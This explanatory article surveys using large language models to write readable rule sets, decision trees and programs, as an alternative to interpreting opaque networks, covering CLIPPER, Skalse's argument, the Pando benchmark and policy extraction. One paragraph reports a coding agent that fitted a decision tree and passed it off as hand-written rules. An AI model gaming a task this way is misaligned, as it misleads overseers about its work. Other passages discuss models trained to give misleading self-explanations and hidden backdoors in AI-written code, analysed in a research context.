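# Using large models to build interpretable models instead of interpreting them

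## What does it mean to build an interpretable model with a large one?

An interpretable model is a predictive model small and simple enough that a person can read how it turns an input into an output. Specialists have long written such models by hand or fitted them to data with purpose-built algorithms. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, to write them. An LLM computes with billions of numerical parameters, so no one can trace by hand how it reaches an answer. But it can write a ten-line program that a person can read in full and use without the LLM.

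A spam filter for text messages can send each incoming message to an LLM for a verdict. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) tests this design with prompts that tell the model to answer only "spam" or "ham" (legitimate messages). Alternatively, the LLM can see a sample of labelled messages once and write, say, ten rules, which then filter messages without it. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a system that works this second way. With 750 labelled messages to learn from, CLIPPER produced rules that mislabelled 2.0% of a held-out test set. SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999 that uses no LLM, mislabelled 3.7%. A filter that let every message through would mislabel about 13.4%, the share of spam in the collection. CLIPPER did less well on YouTube comments, where it mislabelled 8.3% and a conventional tree learner mislabelled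 6.6%.

People might prefer the rules because they cost less, or because they distrust the LLM's own judgement. Kumar and colleagues cite an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident in which AI agents exchanged many messages. METR's staff worked with AI agents to write simple regular expressions (search patterns for text) that sorted the messages. The agents could have sorted the messages directly, but METR had also found that LLM agents tended to describe other agents' reasoning too charitably. Regular expressions can also be wrong, but anyone can check what they match.

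The large model in this arrangement is the generator. What it writes, or helps to write, is the artifact.

### From data to deployment

The work starts with data and a description of the task. CLIPPER's prompt contains up to 100 labelled examples, an explanation of each column in the data, and a request for one rule written as a short Python function. After the LLM returns a candidate rule, an ordinary program around it, called the harness, runs the rule on every training example, including those the LLM never saw. The harness measures how much spam the rule catches and how much legitimate mail it catches by mistake. It discards the rule if it separates the two no better than a default guess.

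This scoring step doesn't rely on the generator's assessment of its own output, and much of what generators write fails it. *Trident* (2026), a malware detector, used an LLM to write 13,998 detection rules from 4,307 malware samples. About 62% of the rules (8,648) remained after tests on labelled data.

The next step is to revise the model. CLIPPER lowers the weight of examples that its accepted rules already get right, raises the weight of those they get wrong, draws a new sample according to those weights, and prompts the generator for another rule. Other systems show the generator its mistakes and prompt it for a rewrite. The repetition is worthwhile. On seven tabular datasets with 1,200 training examples each, Kumar and colleagues measured an average error of 22.4% for the rule-by-rule loop, compared with 24.8% when the same LLM wrote the whole classifier at once.

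A person can then read the resulting rules and remove or amend any of them before they go live. Some of these decisions depend on how much harm a missed detection does compared with a false alarm. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) compares human-written rules with an LLM's. Against one kind of spam, a fake photo share, the human rule caught 231 known spam messages with 9 false alarms, while the LLM's narrower rule caught 202 with none.

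The reviewer also sees only the finished model. Kumar and colleagues asked a coding agent running OpenAI's Sol model to work out readable rules by examining the data. In 10 of 24 runs it downloaded a standard machine-learning library instead, and in one of these it fitted a decision tree and rewrote the tree's splits as if-then statements. The submitted program looked exactly like what the researchers had asked for, but they found the tree-fitting step in the logs.

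Deployment means running the artifact on new inputs, and a spam filter usually needs updating after it is deployed. Early rule-based filters adapted poorly as spammers changed their tactics, according to *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025). This is less of a problem when a machine can rewrite the rules. A CLIPPER learning run on 250 rows of tabular data costs about four cents, so most of the cost of an update probably comes from the new labels and the second human review.

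### The classes of transparent model

A rule set is a collection of if-then conditions. *RLIE* (2025) gives examples for spam, two of which amount to this:

```
IF the text contains "prize" AND the message has an attachment, THEN spam
IF the title is all capitals AND the text contains "free", THEN spam
```

In the simplest version, a message counts as spam if any rule fires. In a rule list, the first matching rule determines the label. CLIPPER takes a weighted vote. Each rule *r*ₜ returns 1 or 0, and the filter predicts spam when *F*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *α*ₜ*r*ₜ(*x*) is positive. The constant *b* is the default, and the weight *α*ₜ is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of spam to legitimate mail that the rule catches, with a tiny correction to avoid division by zero. A rule that catches nine parts spam to one part legitimate mail gets a weight of about 1.1.

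A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer determines the next question:

```
Does the message contain a link?  No: not spam.  Yes: go to the next question.
Is the sender in the address book?  Yes: not spam.  No: spam.
```

Linear models multiply each feature, meaning a quantity computed from the input, by a fixed weight and add up the results. A logistic model turns that sum into a probability:

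```
score = -3.0 + 2.1 * (number of links) + 1.7 * (mentions a prize) - 2.5 * (known sender)
P(spam) = 1 / (1 + exp(-score))
```

A message from a stranger with one link and a prize scores 0.8, which gives a probability of 69%.

A generalized additive model (GAM) also adds up one contribution per feature, but each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. A person reads the model by looking at the curves:

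```
score = -2.0 + f(message length) + g(number of links)
f falls from 1.0 at 20 characters to 0 at 200; g rises from 0 at no links to 2.5 at three
```

A formula relates measured quantities to one another, and symbolic regression is the search for one, structure as well as constants, that fits a set of data. The swing of a pendulum has a familiar one:

```
T = 2 * pi * sqrt(L / g)
T: period in seconds;  L: length in metres;  g: 9.81 metres per second squared
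```

Last comes the short program, which can contain any of the others and do things they cannot:

```
def is_spam(text):
    return "http" in text and ("prize" in text.lower() or "winner" in text.lower())
```

One function that CLIPPER's generator wrote for medical notes finds a platelet count given in thousands and multiplies it by 1,000. A classical rule learner could not produce this function because it searches only over fixed tests of fixed attributes.

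### What counts as readable

"Interpretable" can mean several things when applied to these models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for using the word without defining it, and proposed some narrower notions. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time.

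Lipton divided this notion in two, because following one decision can take much less work than reading the whole model. A full binary tree ten levels deep contains 1,023 questions, but each message passes through only ten. A reader can therefore learn why the filter blocked one message by following ten questions, but may have to go through all 1,023 to learn whether it will ever block a message from a hospital. The gap is smaller for a rule set, because any rule might fire and the reader has to check them all even for one message.

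A separate property, which Lipton called decomposability, is that a person can understand every input, weight and calculation on its own. This rules out models built on anonymous or heavily engineered features. Even intelligible parts can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or a weak immune system.

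No class of model is inherently readable. Lipton held that a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who want simulatability therefore have to impose it, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does so by capping the depth of its trees. CLIPPER's rule sets are mostly small on tabular data, with medians between 4.5 and 13.5 rules across its settings, but in one setting individual runs produced between 1 and 74 rules. Rule counts also slightly understate complexity, since one Python rule can contain several tests.

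Lipton's paper also discusses algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. An artifact produced by an LLM lacks this kind of transparency, however short it is, because the procedure that produced it relies on an opaque network. Kumar and colleagues note that fixing their learner's random seed does not fully determine the code it returns.

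### Where the large model stands

CLIPPER uses an LLM only to build its filter. The finished rules are plain Python and call no language model or other large network, so the filter would keep working if the LLM's provider shut down. It also gives the same answer to the same message every time.

A second approach uses the LLM on every new input. In *RLIE*, an LLM proposes rules and then judges whether each rule applies to the input, and a logistic regression learns how much weight to give each judgement. Readers can inspect the weights, and the rules can capture things a keyword test would miss, such as whether a message creates false urgency. But the judgements come from an opaque model, so readers have to take them on trust, even though they can follow the arithmetic that turns them into a prediction.

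The artifact can also imitate the large model. In this approach, called extraction, one fits a transparent model to a trained network's outputs. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, did this for LLMs fine-tuned as classifiers, using variables that they read off the network's internal activations and named with ordinary words. Over six two-way classification tasks, rules with a single variable matched the network's decision 76.7% of the time on average, and rules with 16 variables matched it 88.8% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Extraction gives model-free inference only if something other than a large network can compute the inputs. J-Miner's variables come from inside the classifier, so Gao and colleagues trained a lightweight text reader to predict them, which lets the rules run without the classifier.

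Those percentages measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which the extracted model and the network give the same output. Fidelity can differ from accuracy, the share of inputs on which a model gives the right output. Suppose a network labels 95 of 100 messages correctly and an extracted rule set agrees with it on 90. If the network is right on all ten messages where they differ, the rule set gets 85 right. If five of those ten are the network's five mistakes, the rule set gets 95 right, the same as the network. At 100% fidelity, the artifact repeats every mistake the network makes. Only accuracy applies to an artifact built straight from labelled data, as CLIPPER's are, because there is no network to compare it with.

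Building an interpretable model differs from post-hoc interpretation, which explains a trained opaque model and leaves it in use. The explanation may be a sentence in plain language, a set of similar past cases, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output. Lipton granted that post-hoc interpretation does not reduce predictive performance, but he worried that someone could, deliberately or not, optimise such explanations to be plausible but misleading. Rules extracted from a network are a post-hoc interpretation while the network still makes the decisions, and become an interpretable model in their own right if they replace it.

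Some researchers instead train networks to be readable from the start, for example with a penalty that pushes most connection weights to zero so that the remaining circuits are small enough to trace. They still deploy a network, and someone still has to work out what its parts do.

### A short history

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s used rules that engineers obtained by interviewing specialists. Rule learners automated part of this work by searching data for rules. William Cohen published one, RIPPER, in 1995 and another, SLIPPER, with Yoram Singer in 1999. These methods suited tables better than text, where thousands of words and their combinations are possible features. In 2023, Aug-imodels used an LLM to help build linear models and decision trees for text. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) argued for a wider programme in a position paper, *Rethinking Interpretability in the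 Era of Large Language Models*. They separated explaining an LLM from using an LLM to explain a dataset, and within the second they distinguished fully interpretable models from partially interpretable ones that chain together calls to an LLM. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex design new kinds of transparent model. Both are coding agents, LLM systems that write, run and revise code largely on their own. The paper graded simulatability by whether another LLM could answer questions about a fitted model from its printed description. CLIPPER, which Cohen co-wrote in October 2026, keeps SLIPPER's outer loop but replaces the search for rules with an LLM.

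## Is writing a transparent model easier than explaining an opaque one?

People who want the abilities of a large network but don't trust it can either study it until they understand it, or have it write a program they understand and use the program instead. Joar Skalse argued for the second approach in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (2023), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

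His argument starts with mathematical proofs. A reader can check a proof line by line, and so can trust it without trusting the mathematician who came up with it. But a chess player whose coach tells her to give up her queen has to trust the coach's skill and motives, or be good enough to judge the move herself.

Much of what people want from AI is closer to the chess move. Skalse listed three existing ways to trust a network's output: check the output itself, understand or test the network, or trust the process that trained it. He proposed a fourth, in which the network writes a readable program and the program produces the output. Someone who has checked a chess program can trust its moves without being able to judge each one.

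Skalse's main example is medical advice. Developers can fine-tune an LLM so that it probably won't recommend homeopathy, but they can't be very sure, because they can't try every input and don't know what all the parameters do. If the LLM writes an expert system instead, a person might be able to verify that no input makes the system recommend homeopathy. Skalse thought GPT-4 could already write a decent system of this kind with a little direction.

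Homeopathy is easy to rule out, though. If the expert system chooses from a list of 200 treatments, a reader can check that homeopathy isn't on the list without following any of the rules. But a reader needs medical knowledge to tell from the rules whether the system picks the right treatment for a patient with chest pain. Mathematics has fixed standards for a valid step in a proof, whereas even formal checking of a medical program would require someone to specify what good advice is.

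A commenter asked how to first make sure that the AI writing the program was safe. Skalse answered that in theory nobody has to, but in practice the AI must be willing to write code without hiding backdoors that reviewers can't detect. He expected this to be much easier than making an autonomous AI safe, because writing software is a short-term task that doesn't require lasting goals. But an AI can depart from its instructions without lasting goals, as Kumar and colleagues' tree-fitting agent did.

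### Two arguments for building

Another commenter turned the proposal into a comparison of difficulty. To interpret, one takes a network that does some task and produces an explanation of it. To build, one takes the same network and produces any program that does the task about as well, plus an explanation of that program. The argument then goes:

1. Anyone who has explained the network has a program that does the task (the network itself) and an explanation of it.
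2. That pair also counts as a solution to the building problem.
3. So building is at most as hard as interpreting.
4. A new program with an explanation is as useful as the old network with an explanation.
5. So researchers lose nothing by aiming to build, and they gain the freedom to use other solutions.

The argument that building a transparent model is at most as hard as explaining an opaque one also holds for partial explanations, but then researchers gain nothing new to deploy. If they can explain a tenth of a network, their solution to the building problem is the same network with a tenth of it explained. A full explanation, complete enough to run, would itself be a transparent program. A partial explanation is rarely enough to build a new model from. For example, someone who learns that a loan model relies on income and postcode still can't write its replacement.

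The argument also depends on the builder having access to the trained network. CLIPPER, for instance, works only from labelled examples and a task description. Training a network is a search through an enormous number of possible computations for one that works. A builder who starts from the data has to repeat that search, and the result must also be readable. So building from scratch could be harder than interpreting a trained network, even if building with access to that network cannot be harder.

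If the aim is to get a task done by something trustworthy, a new program is as good as an explained network, or better. But a separate program is no help if the network stays in use and someone needs to know whether it has hidden objectives; reading a spam filter, for example, reveals very little about the LLM that wrote it.

Skalse's own argument is about which programs exist:

1. A full interpretation of a network describes everything the network does to complete a task, in terms a person can follow.
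2. Someone could write that description out as a transparent program for the task.
3. So if no transparent program exists for a task, nobody can fully interpret a network that does it.

He used the job of a chief executive as an example. He didn't know whether a readable program could do that job, but if none can, nobody will fully explain a network that does it either. So anyone who hopes to fully explain every network has to believe that a readable program exists for every task networks can do.

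This is a good argument against dismissing readable programs while expecting full interpretation to succeed, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the programs. Skalse compared checkable problems to the complexity class NP, which contains problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, though some are very hard to find. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. In a reply to the comments, Skalse accepted that a readable program might exist and still be "infeasibly difficult to find", even with help from powerful AI. According to the post, an LLM may also be unable to write programs for everything it can do itself. The same is true of people, most of whom can recognise a friend's face but couldn't write down a procedure for doing it.

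The argument doesn't apply to partial interpretation either. Even if no readable program can run a company, a test on a network's internals could detect when the network is giving false answers. That might be enough for safety. One commenter suggested that people only need to understand a system well enough to tell that it isn't doing anything problematic.

Skalse also wasn't sure what it would mean for a task to have no interpretable program. In one sense, every task a network can do has a program, because anyone can write out the network's arithmetic, with its billions of numbers, as code. The claim that a task has no interpretable program becomes testable once someone limits the program's size, for example by asking whether any program under 2,000 lines does as well as the network.

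### Can competence fit into readable code?

Several commenters doubted that intelligence can be written as a transparent model. One wrote that intelligence is detailed, messy and full of rules of thumb, and that every known example of it comes from a brain or a large trained network. On this view, its inner workings may have no short description except a very general one, such as "approximate inference over a huge dataset", which could be true without helping anyone predict what the system will do next. Another argued that to play chess well, a program may have to favour some random-looking feature of a position, with no better explanation than that positions with that feature tend to win.

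Skalse replied that advice of this kind can still be readable. For example, the advice that it often helps to solve a maze from the end makes sense without a deeper justification. Every chain of "why" questions stops somewhere, so he was willing to accept a large collection of simple heuristics, provided each one is intelligible.

I think this is right about single heuristics and too generous about large collections of them.

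If a chess program computes a score by adding a separate amount for each of 1,000 features, a person can read the features one at a time. If pairs of features can also change each other's effects, there are 499,500 pairs to consider, and a reader who understands every feature may still be unable to predict which move the program will choose.

Readability also depends on names. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* disputes the common view that models built from logic or probability are readable and neural networks aren't. Its example is a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. Much of the diagram's clarity comes from its labels. If the variables had names like "variable 17" instead of "rain", a reader would have to work out what each one stood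 for, as with the parts of a neural network. LLMs can help by giving variables sensible names, but a reader still has to check that a function called `has_fever` tests for fever.

Ad-hoc rules can also break on unusual inputs. One commenter asked for a task that takes more than a day of human work and where an expert system is more robust than a billion-parameter network trained from scratch on GPT-4's answers. The commenter expected there were none, at least for tasks like judging the sentiment of a text or paraphrasing it. Transparency would help people understand failures afterward, but it wouldn't make the rules more robust.

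Skalse had no example. He thought the main problem with old symbolic systems was the amount of work they took, more than their poor performance. He noted that IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team of experts four years, whereas a fleet of LLM engineers could put 1,000 subjective years into a problem over a weekend. He would also accept some loss of performance in return for transparency. Abundant labour removes one historical obstacle, but it doesn't obviously fix the edge cases, since the natural way to use it is to add more rules, and each new rule can interact with all the others.

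In the most ambitious version of the proposal, an LLM would write a program that could do most human intellectual work. Such a program would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a commenter argued that only an AGI could write one, especially as no such program exists for an LLM to learn from. Skalse agreed, but said the aim was to get systems people can trust without first having to interpret networks, not to avoid building AGI. That answer is consistent, but it means that the opaque and possibly dangerous system comes first. Segerie and Gédéon, in *Constructability*, are more hopeful that plainly coded AI may be feasible in the near future, though they call their proposal speculative. The problem doesn't arise for narrow tasks like spam filtering, where LLMs well short of AGI already write working programs.

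One compromise is to make only part of a program transparent. A chess program, for example, can search through possible moves with readable code and use a network to evaluate the resulting positions. This is easier to understand than a single network that picks moves, and the commenter who suggested it believed that the best engines already worked this way. LLMs could then write 1,000 Python functions that detect features of a position, such as whether White has both bishops or three pawns in front of the king. With those features as input, the evaluation network could presumably be smaller, which would leave less to interpret, but how much smaller would have to be tested. Replacing the network with a weighted sum of the features would make the program even more readable.

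Skalse agreed that competitive programs would probably need some opaque parts, at least in some domains. The location of those parts determines what a reader can check. In the chess program, a reader could confirm that the search considers only legal moves and see how far ahead it looks, but couldn't tell why the network prefers one position to another. That is acceptable in chess, but in a medical program with the same structure, the judgement that most needs checking might happen inside the network.

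### How well does explaining networks work?

If researchers could already explain networks reliably, there would be less reason to build replacements. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested several interpretability methods on networks whose correct explanation was known in advance. The researchers generated random decision trees for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to buy a car, and fine-tuned a small language model to follow each one. Each tree used one to four of the input's ten named fields. One third of the 720 models learned only to give decisions, one third also learned to explain their true rule, and one third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong fields.

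An LLM agent then saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, and in most conditions it also saw the output of one interpretability tool. The agent had to write down the model's rule, and a second LLM applied the agent's version to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that the second LLM predicted correctly. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 percentage points.

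| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None (tree search without an LLM) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

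Relevance patching, which scores how much each input field contributes to the decision, gave the largest gains of any tool that uses the network's internals. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into many separate features, and circuit tracing maps how such features influence one another and the output. Neither reliably beat the ten examples alone. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the unsuccessful tools detected which field the network was representing but gave little indication of whether that field affected the decision.

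The last row matters most for the choice between explaining and building. Its method took a majority vote among sampled decision trees that fitted the ten examples, without using the network's internals. It came within about three points of relevance patching in every condition, though it had the advantage of knowing that the hidden rule was a tree. Looking inside the network helped most when data was scarce. With three examples, relevance patching beat the examples alone by about ten points where explanations were absent or misleading, and the gap narrowed as examples were added. Builders usually have hundreds of examples, so they may lose little by ignoring a network's internals.

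Pando also shows that a readable program can exist and still be hard to find. A tree that uses four fields has only 15 tests, yet every method scored between 57% and 61% on those trees, where always guessing the more common answer would score between 50% and 60%. Relevance patching often identified relevant fields, but the agents also needed the thresholds and the order of the tests. Ten examples are very few to work those out from, and a larger budget would have helped. A coding agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the procedure, and gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

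These were small models with simple planted rules, and the researchers don't claim that the networks store those rules as trees. Success here wouldn't guarantee success on a frontier model. But the setting was favourable, which makes the weak results more worrying for anyone who plans to audit larger models with the same tools.

Asking the model worked best of all when it had learned to explain itself truthfully, but worse than asking nothing when it had learned to mislead. This matters for a proposal from Google DeepMind. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models teach people about themselves through conversation. The model would keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and offer explanations without waiting for a question, to help the user understand its behavior better. One could test this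 by asking the user to predict the model's responses to new inputs. This is a position paper with hypothetical examples, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that methods which inspect the internals may suit high-stakes uses better. They suggest combining the two by questioning a model while researchers alter its internals, so that the researchers can check its account against what they observe. In response to the complaint that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine, they propose that the model write a summary at the end. That summary can be wrong about the network it describes. A program's comments and variable names can be wrong too, but a reader can check the program's behaviour by reading the code, because the code is what runs.

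## How is a trained network turned into a tree, rules or code?

In the simplest kind of extraction, the trained network, called the teacher, labels as many inputs as the builder likes. An ordinary algorithm then fits a tree or a program, called the student, to those labels. This method dates from the 1990s and needs no language model.

### Copying a classifier

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, builds a decision tree from a network trained to sort inputs into two classes. Ordinary tree learners run short of data because each question divides the remaining examples. With 1,000 labelled messages and even splits, a branch five questions deep has only about 31 messages left for choosing the next one. *X-TREPAN* (2015) explains that TREPAN sets a minimum number of examples for each node and, when a node has fewer, generates more inputs and uses the network to label them. At each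 step, TREPAN expands the node with the largest expected gain in fidelity to the network, so even a small tree includes the most useful questions.

Each question in the tree can test several conditions at once. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes these questions as M-of-N splits, which check whether at least M out of N conditions hold. For example, a tree that detects spam could split messages by whether they meet at least two of three conditions: containing a link, mentioning a prize, and coming from a stranger.

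Extra labels seem to help. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) presents a later method that also samples new inputs as the tree grows. Its trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard tree learner, at every size tested.

### Copying an agent

An agent's policy (the function that chooses its actions) is harder to copy than a spam filter because the agent's actions, unlike the filter's verdicts, change what it sees next. The obvious method, behaviour cloning, records the states the teacher visits and the actions it takes there, then fits a student to those pairs.

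Suppose a network steers a car and always keeps to the middle of the lane. A tree fitted to its driving makes a small mistake and drifts toward the edge of the road. The network never drifted, so the tree has no examples of how to steer back, and its next action is close to a guess. If the tree has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it will spend about 37 of its first 100 steps off course on average.

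Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm DAgger fixes this by collecting data where the student goes:

1. Run the teacher and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a student to these pairs.
3. Let the student act, and record the states it reaches.
4. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
5. Fit a new student to the whole dataset and return to step 3.

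The dataset now includes the verge, along with the network's advice on how to leave it.

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, showed that this can favour a student that earns less reward. In their example, with numbers added for illustration, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A prize worth 30 lies just off the corridor near the left end, and one worth 29.5 lies at the right end. The teacher walks left and turns off to collect the larger prize. A student that always goes left disagrees with the teacher only at the turn, but it misses the prize and earns nothing. One that always goes right earns 29.5 despite disagreeing almost everywhere.

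Their own algorithm, VIPER, gives each state a weight:

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min*ₐ* *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the expected total reward from state *s* onward if the teacher follows its usual policy. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward if the teacher takes action *a* first and then returns to that policy. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state.

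VIPER runs DAgger's loop, but before it fits each tree, it resamples the dataset with probabilities proportional to each state's weight, which is the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. Suppose the ball in a game of Pong is about to pass the paddle. Moving up reaches the ball and is worth 0.9 points, staying still is worth −0.8, and moving down is worth −1.0, so the weight is 0.9 − (−1.0) = 1.9. While the ball is flying away, the same actions might be worth 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, so the weight is 0.02. The first state is then 95 times as likely to be drawn as the second. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in validation.

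Because the weight is based only on the worst action, it can overstate a state's importance. If moving up is worth 0.50, staying still 0.49 and moving down −1.0, the state gets a weight of 1.5, even if the student would never move down.

Still, the weighting made trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, the teacher scored the maximum of 21. VIPER matched it with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

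The teacher network also made good trees easier to find. On the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, VIPER found a tree with three nodes that earned the maximum reward of 200. Bastani and colleagues also tried fitted Q-iteration, which trains a tree by trial and error without an already trained teacher, and it had reached only 104.3 after 200,000 practice runs.

### What small policies lose

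Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used behaviour cloning, DAgger and VIPER's weighted variant to distil expert networks that other people had trained into about 40,000 small policies. These were linear models, decision trees, oblique trees (which can test a weighted sum of inputs) and very small neural networks.

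The students almost always matched the experts on classic control problems, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. On average, they fell short on MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots, and on Atari games that supply the positions of objects instead of pixels. The Atari results rest on only about 400 policies. Some compact policies could solve Pong, where 20 numbers describe the state, but none solved Seaquest, which takes 180 numbers. No class of policy was best on every task. A small network offered the best trade-off between reward and readability in the spacecraft task, while a tree offered the best trade-off in Pong.

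Kohler and colleagues used two proxies to compare the readability of policies without human readers. The time a policy takes to choose an action approximates the work of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes approximates the work of reading all of it. Both depend on how someone writes the program, so the researchers first "unfolded" each policy into plain Python that does one operation after another. For example, a linear policy for driving a car up a hill can be written as a single call to a software library, but the unfolded version spells out three weighted sums and the comparisons that pick the largest. Without this step, policies of the same class looked about equally readable whatever their size.

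Trees were more readable than small networks when readability was measured by inference time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when it was measured by program size. The inference-time result agrees with older user studies. However, inference time may understate how much easier a tree is to follow by hand, because a processor can multiply numbers about as fast as it compares them, while a person multiplies more slowly.

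In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) show where the losses occur. They let each tree grow to at most 1,024 leaves, the end points that hold its actions. The table gives average rewards for some of their tasks.

| Task | Teacher network | Extracted tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
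| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Ringer and Tokic think the cap probably explains the losses on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two simulated walking robots. An earlier result from Bastani and colleagues fits that explanation. Their half-cheetah tree had 9,757 nodes, nearly five times as many as a tree with 1,024 leaves, and scored 4,014 to its teacher's 4,189. But that teacher was also much weaker, and a less skilled policy may be easier to copy.

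Ringer and Tokic then prune the trees. Their most successful method is to count how often the running policy passes through each node, remove the least-used nodes in batches, and rerun the policy to check that the reward hasn't fallen too far. On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, this cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. The reward varied a lot between episodes, and some intermediate trees did worse than the final ones. Pruning by use may also remove a branch that the agent needs only in emergencies. The reward check can catch this only if an emergency occurs during the test runs.

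A tree trained to copy a teacher's policy has to reproduce the teacher's unimportant choices along with the important ones, which can make the tree larger than good performance requires. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a slippery maze. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree that expresses it is four questions deep. A tree two questions deep can't express that policy, but it can express another that takes only 13.3 steps. The researchers use a complete model of the environment to search among small trees for the best performer. In a model with 1.5 million states, they cut a tree from 236 questions to 22 and lost less than 1% of its performance.

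### A tree that beat its teacher

Low fidelity can even coincide with better performance. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated grid of 14 substations by changing how equipment connects inside the substations. They then recorded the network's choices in states where some line carried more than 85% of its limit, and fitted a tree of 199 nodes to those choices.

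The tree picked the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states. It kept the grid running to the end in 59 of 100 new episodes of up to three weeks each, compared with 37 for the network and 3 for a controller that did nothing.

Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and sometimes chose a poor action at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. Making the network always take its first choice might therefore have achieved some of the tree's gain. The task was also easy to compress, because the network mostly used two of its 219 available actions. The tree wasn't always safer. In one episode it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

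The two controllers also relied on different information, the network mainly on how heavily each line was loaded and the tree mainly on which equipment was connected to which busbar. An engineer who reads the tree could therefore be badly wrong about the network. This matters when the original agent stays in charge, as it does in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which uses DAgger to copy an agent into a tree and an LLM to put the tree's path to a decision into words. People who read these explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately. That is good evidence that the explanations are useful, but it doesn't establish that the agent reaches its decisions the way the tree does.

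### Reading a program out of the network

A more direct approach is to find the algorithm inside the network and write it down. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks. These read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. Their system, MIPS, works as follows:

1. Search for the smallest network that does the task with perfect accuracy.
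2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler equivalent form, and round those that are almost whole numbers.
3. Record the hidden states, group them into clusters, and work out which bits or whole numbers the clusters represent.
4. Tabulate how each state and input determine the next state and the output, find short formulas that reproduce the tables, and put the formulas into a Python loop.

For instance, if a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap between them is a multiple of 1.5. MIPS can then treat the values as the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2.

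In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which stood for two bits. One was the output digit and the other was the carry. With clearer variable names, the core of the program MIPS wrote is the method children learn for adding in columns:

```
for s, t in zip(first_number, second_number):
    digit = carry ^ s ^ t
    carry = (carry + s + t) > 1
```

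The simplification in step 2 makes the resulting program easier to read. Without it, the program for summing the last five numbers in a list was full of constants such as 198 and 483, but with it the program stored the five numbers and added them up.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30 and failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. This is weak evidence about how extraction compares with asking an LLM today, because GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date and the researchers left out tasks their networks couldn't learn. The failures are more informative. On some tasks, noise put a few wrong entries in a table, and no short formula fitted it. On others, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network had stored information as continuous quantities that don't fall into clusters.

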